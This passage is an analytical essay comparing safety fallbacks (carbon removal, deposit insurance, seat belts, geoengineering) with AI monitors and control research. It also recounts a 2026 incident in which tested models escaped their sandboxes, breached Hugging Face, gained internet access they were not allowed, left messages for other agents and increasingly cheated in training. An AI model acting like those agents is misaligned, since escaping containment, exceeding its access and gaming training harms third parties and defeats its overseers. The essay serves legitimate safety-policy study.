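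The three total 371 to 545 gigatonnes, several times the 80 to 176 gigatonnes that McLaren estimated the world could still emit from 2020 within the 1.5 °C limit. They would add 0.6 to 0.9 °C of warming under a mid-range estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon, and up to 1.4 °C under a high estimate.

McLaren describes this as a plausible worst case, so it isn't a forecast. The figure for mitigation foregone, which makes up 80% of the lower total, assumes that people would abandon all the expensive cuts. It measures how much they could drop and provides no evidence that they would. McLaren also leaves out ways removal might help emission cuts, such as by making equipment for capturing carbon at power stations cheaper. He still thinks the world will need removal.

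A more basic objection to using models as evidence is that a model built to minimise the cost of reaching a temperature target, and to discount future costs, will replace early cuts with late removal whatever real governments would do. *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?* (Carton, Hougaard and colleagues, 2023) finds that researchers commonly recognise deterrence in modelled pathways but disagree about whether it happens in the real world. Much of the disagreement is over method. Carton and colleagues think studies of individuals are of limited value because they leave out the industries and political interests that might use a promise of removal to resist regulation.

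Case studies of those interests are now appearing, including a European set introduced by Markusson, Buck and colleagues in *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*. In Denmark, the expectation that farmers will bury large amounts of biochar, a kind of charcoal, has helped justify continued intensive livestock farming. European Union rules allow carbon removal by forests and farmland to count against emissions from transport. Markusson and colleagues do not claim that the people promoting removal necessarily intend to delay emissions cuts. The cases show how the promise of removal can relieve pressure on an industry, but not how much the industry would have cut its emissions without that promise.

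Data on companies are more reassuring. In *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies*, Stolz and Probst (2025) examined 89 multinational airlines, carmakers and oil and gas companies. Some buy carbon credits, each of which certifies that somebody else has cut, avoided or removed a tonne of emissions. The number of credits a company used was not significantly related to the change in its direct emissions over about five years, or to the ambition of its targets. Most companies spent too little on credits for it to matter. Even the five largest buyers spent, on average, only about 1% as much on credits as on capital investment.

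The exceptions were airlines with very large offsetting programmes. easyJet spent 2.7% as much on credits as on capital investment and Delta spent 1.8%, and Stolz and Probst found that this spending competed with the airlines' efforts to cut their own emissions. Both ended their large programmes in 2022. There could still be a moderate effect overall that the study missed, because it compared the emissions of only 78 companies, and companies that buy credits may differ from others in ways that are hard to adjust for. *Correlation or Causation?*, a study by the German environmental research institute Öko-Institut, is about the difficulty of telling whether credits change what companies do. Also, companies can already buy credits, whereas McLaren's main concern is removal that doesn't exist yet.

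Governments have relied on promises of this kind before. For years, new coal power plants won approval on condition that they were "carbon capture and storage ready", according to Green Alliance's *Wishful thinking about carbon removal is slowing down climate action* (2020). The plants would emit from the day they opened, while the capture equipment was left for later. Carbon removal is also growing slowly. The world removes roughly 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide each year, and the G20 countries' pledges would add only 214 to 265 million tonnes by 2030, according to Oxford Smith School's *G20 pledges lack credible carbon removal alongside emission cuts* (2025). Spread evenly over 80 years, the removals in the IPCC's pathways would average about 3 to 13 billion tonnes a year. The pathways leave most of the removal until later in the century, so a slow start does not prove that removal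 will fail. But the emission cuts it replaces come much sooner.

### Insured banks

Deposit insurance guarantees that a bank's customers will get their money back if the bank fails. It prevents runs, in which customers who fear a failure all withdraw at once and so cause one. But it gives customers less reason to care what the bank does with their money.

Suppose a bank has $5 million from its owners and $95 million in insured deposits. It can make safe loans that will be worth $102 million, or risky ones that are equally likely to be worth $120 million or $70 million, an average of $95 million. After the bank repays its depositors, the safe loans leave the owners with $7 million. The risky loans leave them with either $25 million or nothing, an average of $12.5 million, because the insurer covers the shortfall when the loans do badly. Without insurance, depositors who understood the risk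 would demand a promise of $120 million to make up for the times they got back only $70 million. That would leave the owners nothing, so they would choose the safe loans.

Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?*, tested this prediction with data on 61 countries from 1980 to 1997. They found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely. The effect was stronger where the insurance covered more of people's deposits and where a standing fund backed it, perhaps because both made the promise more believable. It was also stronger where the government ran the scheme and where banks were free to set interest rates, which lets a risky bank attract money by offering higher rates.

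Deposit insurance did more damage in countries with weak institutions. Once depositors stop watching a bank, a supervisor has to do it, and supervisors can't do much without reliable accounts and courts that enforce their orders. In *Deposit Insurance Around the Globe*, Kane and Demirguc-Kunt (2001) reviewed the evidence on how the design of an insurance scheme interacts with the quality of a country's institutions. They noted that insurance was spreading even to countries with poorly developed institutions, and questioned whether it was wise to encourage this.

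Governments may introduce deposit insurance because their banks are already in trouble, in which case insurance and crises would occur together even if insurance were harmless. Studies of how banks behaved after insurance was introduced partly address this problem. *Deposit insurance adoption and bank risk taking* (2013) describes a study by Ioannidou and Penas, who used banks' internal loan ratings in Bolivia and found that banks became more likely to make risky loans once insurance was in place. Another study, by DeLong and Saunders, found that American banks took more risk after the United States adopted deposit insurance in 1933. Other changes at the time could explain either result, especially in the United States during the Depression. But the Bolivian study measured the riskiness of the loans themselves, which insurance should in theory affect, so deposit insurance is the best-supported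 example of a fallback that makes people less careful.

### Drivers in seat belts

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people who feel safer in a seat belt drive less carefully. The belt would still protect them in a crash, but there would be more crashes, and the extra deaths could cancel the lives saved. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further and proposed that drivers aim for a fixed level of risk, so they would eventually offset the full benefit of any safety device. The toy developer on the exponential curve behaves the same way.

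If Peltzman was right, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should die as more drivers buckle up, because reckless drivers endanger them and a car's seat belts don't protect them. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) tests this with data from all 50 US states and the District of Columbia between 1983 and 1997. New York passed the first American seat belt law in December 1984 and other states followed at different times, so Cohen and Einav could compare states that had just changed their laws with states that had not.

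Some earlier studies had found that deaths among people outside the car rose with belt use. Cohen and Einav found the same association in a simple comparison, but it disappeared when they compared each state with itself over time. People are also more likely to buckle up when the roads are dangerous, which can make belts look harmful, so Cohen and Einav used only the changes in belt use that they could attribute to the laws. Primary laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, raised use by about 22 percentage points. Secondary laws, which police could enforce only after stopping the driver for something else, raised it by about 11.

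With this method, a 10% rise in belt use cut deaths among people in cars by about 1.3%. This figure already includes any extra deaths in cars from careless driving. Deaths among people outside cars fell by an estimated 0.4%, with a 95% range from a fall of about 2.8% to a rise of about 2.0%. At the time, roughly 35,000 people a year died in cars and 5,000 outside them, so a 1.3% fall in deaths in cars saves about 455 lives a year, and a 2.0% rise in deaths outside them adds about 100 deaths. Even at the pessimistic end of the range, then, extra deaths outside cars would offset less than a quarter of the lives saved.

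Careless driving may still have offset some of the benefit to people inside cars. Cohen and Einav calculated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the federal government's estimate of 5,536. Careless driving could explain part of the gap, but the federal estimate may also have been too high, or the last people to start wearing belts may have been unusual drivers. Cohen and Einav also could not explain why, in one version of their analysis, primary laws were associated with about 9% more deaths outside cars.

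Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the study with data up to 2019, by which time 21 more states had moved from secondary to primary laws. Primary laws reduced deaths in cars by 5% to 9%, and the rise in deaths outside cars was no longer significant with the longer data. When they weighted states by population, three of four versions of the analysis showed significantly more deaths outside cars after states strengthened their laws, but most of their other tests showed no such effect. Drivers may therefore offset a little of the benefit in some places, but they do not cancel it.

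### Conditions that predict offsetting

These four fallbacks differ in ways that help to explain the results. The table gives a simplified comparison.

| | Seat belts | Deposit insurance | Carbon removal | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit before anything goes wrong | Very little | Cheaper money for the bank | Expensive cuts can wait | Little |
| Does the decision-maker bear the loss? | Mostly | Only up to the owners' stake | Mostly later generations | Partly |
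| Is the primary effort required separately? | Yes, by traffic law | Depends on supervision | Often not | Yes, where emission targets exist |
| Do plans count it before it exists? | No | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Evidence of offsetting | Little | More crises | Large in models, disputed in practice | Not measured |

Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and several of the conditions occur together. Examining these conditions is still more useful than asking whether people in general become complacent, because we can check whether each condition holds for a particular AI backstop.

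Drivers know they are wearing a belt, so knowing about protection does not seem to be enough to make people take more risks. An insured bank also has a benefit it can use every day, since it can borrow cheaply to make risky loans. An AI company gets a similar benefit if a monitor allows it to release a model months earlier or with fewer tests. A government's emergency power to shut the model down is more like a seat belt, as long as nobody relaxes the conditions for release because of it.

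The bank example also shows that a fallback can make someone other than the people it protects less careful. Deposit insurance protects depositors, who then stop watching their bank, and the bank takes more risk. Customers and investors who believe that a kill switch will protect them may likewise stop asking an AI company about its alignment work. The company could then cut that work even if it never believed in the switch.

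AI developers, like drivers, bear some of the loss from a failure. A serious accident could ruin the company, and a global catastrophe would harm its staff too. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so much of the damage from a very large failure would fall on people other than its owners, as it does with a bank. Drivers are the most thoroughly studied of the four groups, but banks are more like AI developers in this respect.

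Separate requirements could limit the damage. A driver who feels safe still has to obey the speed limit, and a country can't meet an emission target by building sea walls. It can often meet a net target with removals, which is why McLaren wants separate targets for removals and for emission cuts. Ampah, Jin and colleagues also conclude in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions* (2025) that requiring both separately could help prevent deterrence. A promise to do both is much weaker. *Beyond 'doing both'* (2026) criticises companies and governments that say the world needs removals as well as cuts without specifying how much of each. An AI company could make the same vague promise about monitoring and alignment. But a separate requirement for alignment would be harder to enforce than a speed limit or an emission target, because alignment has no agreed unit of measurement.

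The airline case shows, as the other cases don't, that a fallback has to be expensive enough to compete with other safety work for the budget. A monitor that takes 1% of an AI company's safety budget can't displace much alignment work through its cost alone, but a large monitoring programme could.

AI developers most resemble governments when they plan around safeguards that nobody has built. A company might postpone difficult alignment research because it expects that, by the time its models become dangerous, it will have much better monitors or AI systems that can do the research. The company might be right, just as carbon removal might arrive on time. But if it is wrong, it will have lost the years in which it could have done the work.

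Testing a fallback early can correct such expectations. In 1988 the oceanographer John Martin and the science writer John Gribbin proposed adding iron to the sea to feed algae, which would absorb carbon dioxide and carry some of it to the bottom. Critics feared that even safe experiments would distract people from cutting emissions. But more than a dozen field experiments raised doubts about how much carbon the method would store, and policymakers and funders turned to other kinds of removal. In a later study, fewer than 10% of experts who favoured a mix of removal methods wanted this one included. Bodansky and Parker, who cite the study, think that banning the experiments would have left the early claims untested, and that governments might then have turned to the method in a crisis.

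## Examining what AI developers and officials do

The argument over AI backstops has had less data to go on than the one over iron fertilisation, where experiments at sea did much to weaken the early claims. Researchers have argued about backstops mostly in essays and comment threads. OpenAI has since provided more concrete information in two accounts of what it changed after its models escaped from a test in the summer of 2026.

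### The dispute over research priorities

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wants monitors as an extra layer of protection in case a company's models are less aligned than it thinks. He writes in *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* that monitors that look for suspicious behaviour are cheap and have "basically no downside". But he doesn't think a monitor justifies deploying a model that the company already knows is poorly aligned, because nobody can be sure how much protection the monitor gives.

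To measure that protection, a company can have a team train a model to get past the monitor. If the model fails, the monitor may be strong, or the team may have missed a strategy or failed to draw out everything the model can do. Leike thinks researchers understand too little about drawing out a model's abilities to tell which. A developer that relies on the monitor anyway is choosing its alignment work based on a catch rate it can't measure and may well overestimate. Leike also wrote that backstops added little because AI did not yet pose much misalignment risk, but the incidents of 2026 have made this the weakest part of his case.

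John Wentworth's objection in *The Case Against AI Control Research* would hold even if everyone knew the catch rate exactly. Backstop research concentrates on the chance that the first very capable AI systems will deliberately deceive their developers, but Wentworth thinks most of the danger comes later. In the scenario he considers most typical, a company asks an early system to work out how to align a much stronger one. The resulting research looks right but isn't, and the company relies on it to build the stronger system. A monitor that watches for deception wouldn't catch the error, because the early system isn't trying to deceive anyone.

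Suppose the chance of disaster is 50%, with 10 percentage points coming from early systems that scheme against their developers and 40 from the later failures Wentworth describes. A perfect backstop against scheming would remove 10 points. Alignment research could reduce the risk by the same amount by preventing a quarter of the later failures. Wentworth says many researchers put the chance of successful scheming by early systems at 2% to 20%. He finds that range sensible but disagrees with them about how much other danger there is.

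Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, one of the main proponents of backstop research, replied that Wentworth had described its limitations fairly. He still saw no reason to give it less than about 20% of all safety research effort. Preventing an early system from escaping or sabotaging research seems robustly good to him, and he thinks sceptics should have to show otherwise, though he admits that he has never justified a figure in detail. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had traced their disagreement to how likely early systems are to scheme and how hard scheming would be to fix, but had not argued it out.

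Mark Xu, who guessed that his readers should divide about equally between the two fields, argues that people should move between them until one more person would reduce the chance of catastrophe by the same amount in either. In the illustration above, alignment research addresses four times as much risk. But if one more alignment researcher would remove 0.01 points of risk and one more backstop researcher would remove 0.03, the next person should work on backstops. Xu thinks backstops are the easier problem because security specialists have long experience of guarding secrets against insiders. A critic in the comments objects that a thousand easy contributions can add up to almost nothing if none of them relieves the bottleneck. The objection is fair, but acting on it requires knowing where the bottleneck is.

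Xu also expects backstops to give alignment research more time. Early AI systems will probably do some of that research, and a company that can stop them from escaping can use them for longer. Some projects advance both backstops and alignment, such as studying models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, replied to Xu that backstops could instead reduce the time available. He argued that a company that can safely use unaligned models will earn more from them, which speeds up the race and makes a pause harder to arrange. (The labs in Gan's race model also speed up when a backstop makes speed less dangerous.) Dai also doubts that such models would help much with alignment, because parts of the problem are philosophically confusing and hard to check. He expects companies to use them to build backstops for still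 stronger models, and the arrangement to become more fragile each time.

One respondent tried to identify what would have to happen for Dai's worry to be justified. Backstop research might speed up AI a great deal, for example by six months when powerful systems were otherwise five years away. Success with early systems might give people false comfort about later ones. Or backstops might prevent alarming incidents that would have persuaded people to take costly precautions. The respondent was very sceptical of the speed-up, arguing that the same people could accelerate AI far more, perhaps by 5%, if they worked directly on making it more capable. The respondent also doubted that false comfort would make much difference, because a company that wants to build a stronger model would probably have found some other excuse. Aldy raised the same doubt about geoengineering.

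In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), Jan Kulveit argues that backstops could increase risk by preventing alarming incidents. He expects that if a company had no backstop, society would usually still stop the misaligned systems the backstop would have caught, but later and after some visible damage. That damage would frighten people into acting, just as governments regulated aviation safety only after people died. If the backstop works, he expects the company to announce blandly that its safeguards performed as designed, and carry on. He compares this to a dam that can hold back a ten-year flood but not a fifty-year one. People feel safe enough to build houses by the river, so the bigger flood does more damage than it would have without the dam.

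Kulveit's critics answer that a warning is useless unless somebody notices it. If a model quietly sabotages research or runs unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, outsiders won't see it, and without a monitor the company may not either. An escape might alarm more people if it were stopped later, but a capable system would have good reason to wait until it was likely to succeed. Another commenter thinks it is wrong to let a medium-sized catastrophe happen in the hope that people will learn from it. Kulveit replies that he isn't asking anyone to create one.

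Kulveit, one of the sharpest critics of backstop research, thinks backstops probably do move some money and staff away from alignment, but he doesn't consider this their main effect. Like Dai, he worries more about what companies and governments will do with the safety they think they have.

### Which claims evidence could settle

Much of this dispute is about systems that do not exist yet, but several of the claims make predictions that somebody could check now.

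| Claim | A test | What would get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Backstops bring releases forward | Compare how long similar models wait for release before and after a company adopts a new monitor | Companies put their best monitors on their riskiest models |
| Backstops create false comfort | Have staff estimate a monitor's catch rate before a hard test, then compare | The test may be easier than a real failure |
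| Incidents that a backstop stops lead to little change | Log stopped and damaging incidents, and record what the company changed afterwards | Companies can keep stopped incidents quiet |
| Backstops buy time for alignment | Count the usable alignment results from models that a company would not have dared to run otherwise | Some results are very hard to check |
| Researchers leave alignment for backstops | Follow the same people's work for several years | Many projects serve both fields |

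Tracking researchers would also test a complaint from a commenter on Xu's post, who says that people who take up backstop research mostly come up with new commercial uses for AI, and rarely with ways to solve alignment or bring about a pause.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, has proposed something close to the log of incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants companies to record misbehaviour by their agents systematically and investigate what caused the worst cases, ideally with independent researchers. METR has already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. To test Kulveit's claim, the log would also have to record what each company did after each incident, including those that harmed nobody.

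Wentworth's main claim is that most of the danger lies in later systems. No such test exists for this claim, because by the time anyone could observe those systems, it would be too late to change how much effort went into alignment.

### What OpenAI did in July and August 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had left its usual safeguards off for these tests. The models its customers use come with standing instructions, an automatic reviewer of the model's actions and classifiers that look for unsafe behaviour. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. These monitors covered many of the company's biggest training runs and most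 of its internal coding agents, but not these tests.

OpenAI had a reason to relax some of these safeguards, because a company cannot measure how well a model can hack without letting it try. But that does not explain the missing monitors, since software that reads a model's reasoning and raises an alarm does not have to lower the model's test score.

Afterwards OpenAI checked what the safeguards would have done. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI's current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. These results are impressive, but OpenAI had already used hindsight to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so they are weaker evidence of how a monitor would do against a failure nobody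 has seen before. A model's written reasoning also does not always reveal its real aims.

Monitoring also requires someone to act on the findings. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant that behavior was. They fixed the security holes they could see, and the tests resumed.

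OpenAI announced its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, of its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that other research and work on products for customers continued. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety concerns.

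During the pause, the company redirected staff to security, safety and alignment. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its models at the time. When one of the most serious alerts goes off, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity.

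OpenAI also changed its alignment training. It now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout. It had found that its models rarely gave up, even though no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, so it is expanding training that rewards a model for recognising an impossible task and stopping. It also reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one training run. Monitoring can help alignment researchers by revealing such problems, although in this case OpenAI found the cheating only after training had reinforced it.

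### Reliance on containment or ordinary oversight

A critic of backstops could argue that OpenAI trusted its sandbox, the isolated computer in which each model worked, too much. In this account, OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox and expected it to contain any misbehaviour, so nobody felt much need to watch the models inside it or to deal with their growing tendency to cheat. The company accelerated its alignment training only when the sandbox failed. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped to investigate the incident at OpenAI's offices, calls concentrating only on securing test environments a "losing battle", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). She says that models with the same motives will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes.

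One could just as easily blame the incident on patchy oversight, and companies make oversight mistakes with or without a sandbox to rely on. OpenAI had put its monitors where it thought the risk was highest, but it misjudged where that was. A team noticed something odd, but the news did not reach the right people. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that keeping close tabs on what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring".

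Even if the critic is right about the sandbox, it mostly displaced another backstop, the monitors that OpenAI left out. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that it would have done more alignment work if it had trusted its sandbox less. The best evidence that it would have is the rise in cheating, but OpenAI discovered that rise only when it looked back, so it can't have decided to tolerate it.

The response doesn't settle the question either, because we would expect it under both readings. In the toy model, a developer that lowers its estimate of its backstop's catch rate from 0.9 to 0.5 raises its alignment work from 2.30 units to 3.91. A developer that still trusts the backstop, but now thinks it would lose 500 instead of 100 from an uncaught failure, makes the same increase. An observer who saw only the increase could not tell whether the company trusted containment less or had become more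 worried about what its models could do.

OpenAI had another reason to act. On 7 August it decided that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the breach, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. According to Forlini, OpenAI had committed in that policy to pausing development at that point, and the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Some of the extra alignment work might therefore have happened without any breach.

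The published facts should barely change the view of someone who began by thinking the two readings equally likely. Suppose the facts had an 80% chance of turning out as they did if OpenAI relied too much on containment, and a 70% chance if its oversight was merely patchy (both figures are guesses). The odds then go from even to 8 to 7, which puts the probability of the reliance reading at 53%. Ten independent cases like this one would raise it only to 79%. An internal document from before July in which a manager put off alignment work because they trusted the sandbox would be stronger evidence than all ten cases. If such a document is six times as likely under the reliance reading, finding one would raise the probability from 50% to 86%.

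Outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the models' motives, concentrating on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. They relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack, to read more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigation was not designed to address the question about reliance, which concerns what managers were thinking in the months before.

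Other companies could provide a comparison. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. It also reports that Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured the model's internet access. If companies with stronger containment had been doing less alignment work before these incidents, that would be some evidence that containment crowds out alignment work. But a careful company may well do more of both, which would hide the effect.

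The episode partly fits Kulveit's prediction that people act on damage and ignore near misses. The odd behaviour in May harmed no outsider and led to no timely response. The breach led to a much larger response, and Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* (2026) reports that by the end of July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for tools to slow development. The finding about Astra fits less well. It came from inside the company and hurt nobody, yet it contributed to a pause, apparently because OpenAI had written down in advance what it would do.

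### Spending on alignment and on backstops

Shlegeris's 20% and Xu's 50% are proposals for dividing research effort. OpenAI has published a figure for the resources it actually uses on a backstop. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the amount varies a lot between tasks.

That is much more than Leike seems to have had in mind when he called monitors cheap. It is also large enough to compete with other work, as the airlines' offsetting programmes did when they reached 2% or 3% of capital investment. If a research group has a fixed 100 units of computing power and has to monitor everything it runs, monitoring takes about 17 units and leaves about 83 for research. If the cut falls evenly across the group's research, alignment experiments shrink by a sixth.

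The cut may not affect all projects equally. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI is absorbing the cost of monitoring instead of charging customers for it. Some of that money could come from projects that make models more capable. The company also said that it was moving safety and alignment work to its new secure systems ahead of other research. Alignment's share of the computing power in use may even have risen while much of the other work waited, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it did without the before-and-after figures.

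Its other costs are harder to interpret. Experts told Forlini that the computing power for investigating the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that was a one-time expense. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company has also devoted more computing power to understanding how its systems reason, which could help with both alignment and monitoring.

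The evidence on staff is mixed. OpenAI said that it had moved people to security, safety and alignment, but its announcement did not give the number for each. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that several of the company's safety leaders had recently left, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and the former head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam. The departures might mean that alignment had lost standing in the company, but they might also have nothing to do with backstops. They also don't show how many people remained or what those people worked on.

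Anyone who obtains a company's figures should look at amounts as well as shares. If a company doubles its safety staff from 50 to 100 and its alignment staff grows from 30 to 40, the share working on alignment falls from 60% to 40%, even though the number of people doing that work rises by a third. How the company classifies its staff can matter even more. In a team of 100 where 30 people work only on alignment, 30 only on backstops and 40 on projects that serve both, the company could honestly report an alignment share of anything from 30% to 70%. A change in that share is informative only if the company has kept its definitions the same.

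### How safety frameworks credit monitoring

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Leike mentions that monitoring could help a company comply with these frameworks. Whether that weakens alignment work depends on what the framework requires. If it only limits residual risk, a company with a better monitor can comply with a worse-aligned model, and company policy would then allow the same complete offset as in the toy developer's case.

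A framework that requires separate evidence of alignment doesn't have this effect. OpenAI's recent statements mostly describe such a framework. The company lists monitoring, alignment and security as safeguards that reinforce one another, and it was holding back its largest training run until it had both validated its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. By that description, a better monitor alone would not be enough to restart the run. However, OpenAI also says it adapts the safeguards to each model's capabilities, surroundings and level of risk, which could allow it to accept weaker evidence of alignment for a model it monitors closely.

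A commenter on Kulveit's essay saw similar leeway in *How we think about safety and alignment*, an earlier OpenAI document. It said that the company might respond to risks by putting a model in a constrained environment or limiting it to trusted users. Most readers would take this to be about people misusing AI, but the commenter thought it would also allow OpenAI to keep using a model internally after learning that it was misaligned, provided that the constraints were strong enough. The backstop would then stand in for alignment, which is the use that Leike rejects. But this is one reader's interpretation, and even if it is right, OpenAI may never use the permission.

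OpenAI is rewriting its main framework, most of which dates from 2023, to cover all three safeguards in both training and deployment. The main thing to check in the new version is whether it lets a company that fails to show good alignment make up for it with more monitoring.

### Reassurance from officials

Officials can affect alignment work by telling people that somebody already has the danger under control. President Trump did this repeatedly in September 2026. He phoned a technology conference and told thousands of executives, investors and founders that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). The same day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail"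 AI needs*).

Of these remarks, the one about existing powers comes closest to a claim about a backstop, and it has some basis. Scribner notes that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. But having power over a company doesn't mean being able to stop a model that is already running out of control. Trump also said his administration had stopped people in AI from doing bad things, without saying what those things were. Members of Congress who backed the AI Kill Switch Act evidently thought the existing powers were not enough.

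None of this shows that anyone reduced their alignment work. Trump had opposed AI regulation since his return to office and gave other reasons for doing so, mainly the race with China. He may have used the reassurance to defend a policy he already preferred, as Gingrich may have done with geoengineering. His position had also shifted over the summer. In late July, soon after the breach, he suggested further controls on AI. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that by 13 September he still accepted that some regulation was necessary, but gave no specifics and blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces". No new backstop took effect in those weeks that could explain the change.

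The companies did not seem reassured. Trump was answering Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who had agreed that AI was becoming powerful enough to warrant a slowdown. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that Altman and Amodei could control the pace themselves without new rules. Cotra thinks the problem needs rules enforced on every company. If officials leave restraint to the companies while each company waits for rules that bind its rivals, alignment work could suffer even if no one has much faith in a backstop. Showing that official reassurance caused the damage would take more specific evidence, such as a legislature that cut a research grant, or a company that cut an alignment team, and gave the government's power to intervene as the reason.

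## Estimating the damage if a backstop fails or is withdrawn

A company or government that cuts alignment work because it trusts a backstop may see no harm for years while the backstop works. If the backstop fails or is withdrawn, the damage depends on how far the hidden problem has grown and how quickly someone can restore the protection. Climate researchers have run detailed simulations of the equivalent danger in solar geoengineering, which they call "termination shock". For AI, there are only illustrative examples and some early measurements.

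### How hidden warming returns

If people keep emitting greenhouse gases while they spray particles into the stratosphere, the spraying has to offset more warming every year. When the spraying stops, the particles fall out and the temperature climbs to about the level it would have reached without geoengineering. But most of that rise happens within about a decade, so ecosystems, farms and cities have much less time to adjust.

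*The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management* (Jones, Haywood and colleagues, 2013) compared 11 climate models running the same scenario. Carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year, and the sun was dimmed for 50 years to offset the warming. By the end of that period, carbon dioxide was about 64% higher, but the average temperature had risen by only 0.12 °C, compared with 1.33 °C in runs without the dimming. The dimming was therefore offsetting about 1.2 °C of warming.

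In the models, the sun then returned to full strength. On average, 63% of the hidden warming returned within 6.3 years. The share still to come after t years is e^(−t/6.3), so half had returned after about 4.4 years and 80% after ten. In the first decade after the stop, the planet warmed 4.1 times as fast as in the runs without dimming, with individual models ranging from 2.4 to 7 times. Temperature and rainfall increased rapidly in all 11 models, but the results for plant growth differed. Jones and colleagues stress that the scenario is idealised, and carbon dioxide is currently rising by less than 1% a year.

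Simulations with four climate models suggest that in the ten years after a sudden stop to sulphur dioxide injections, a typical species on land would have to move 10.4 kilometres a year to stay at the same temperature. That is more than four times the speed that recent climate change has required, and animals have so far shifted their ranges by only about 1.7 kilometres a year. The simulations assumed moderate emissions and a yearly injection of five million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, about a quarter of what Pinatubo released, from 2020 until 2070. The spraying then stops overnight and never resumes, because the scenario is meant to show the upper end of the danger.

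### Whether anyone would restart the spraying

In *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, Parker and Irvine (2018) point out that almost all earlier research had studied the effects of permanently stopping the spraying and ignored how likely that was. They argue that a shock would occur only if the spraying was hiding a lot of warming, stopped suddenly, and stayed off for many months.

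About half of the eventual warming from a sudden change arrives within a decade. If people can tolerate an extra 0.2 °C per decade, they can therefore switch off up to 0.4 °C of cooling at once. Withdrawing a larger amount at that pace would take 50 years per degree.

Parker and Irvine are optimistic mainly because the warming would take time to return. A month after the last flight, 92% of the particles would still be in the stratosphere, and half would remain after eight months. The oceans also warm slowly. Any capable country that kept spare aircraft could resume the spraying before temperatures rose much. Parker and Irvine assume the equipment would cost $50 billion, plus $12.5 billion a year to run. They calculate that China or the United States could lose 70% of its economy and still pay for the programme with less than 1% of what was left. By comparison, the Second World War shrank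 Europe's economy by 21%.

If several countries can spray, no single government can end the cooling. Parker and Irvine admit that people harmed by the spraying might therefore be unable to stop it, especially if they are poor.

Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double Catastrophe*, had already described a case in which spare aircraft would not help. A pandemic or nuclear war destroys every country's ability to keep spraying. The survivors, already short of fuel, fertiliser and trade, then face warming of around 2 °C per decade. Farmers might not know which crops to plant from one year to the next, and the scientists who could have advised them would be gone. Baum and colleagues cannot rule out that this would end advanced civilisation for good or even cause human extinction. They consider the scenario plausible but do not estimate its probability.

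They suggest comparing the chance of permanent collapse with and without geoengineering. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a global disaster while the spraying is under way. The disaster stops the spraying, and the returning warming raises the chance of permanent collapse after the disaster from 10% to 30%. Geoengineering then adds 0.05 × 0.20, or one percentage point, to the overall chance of permanent collapse. On this rule, it is worth using only if it lowers the chance of permanent collapse from climate change itself by more than one point.

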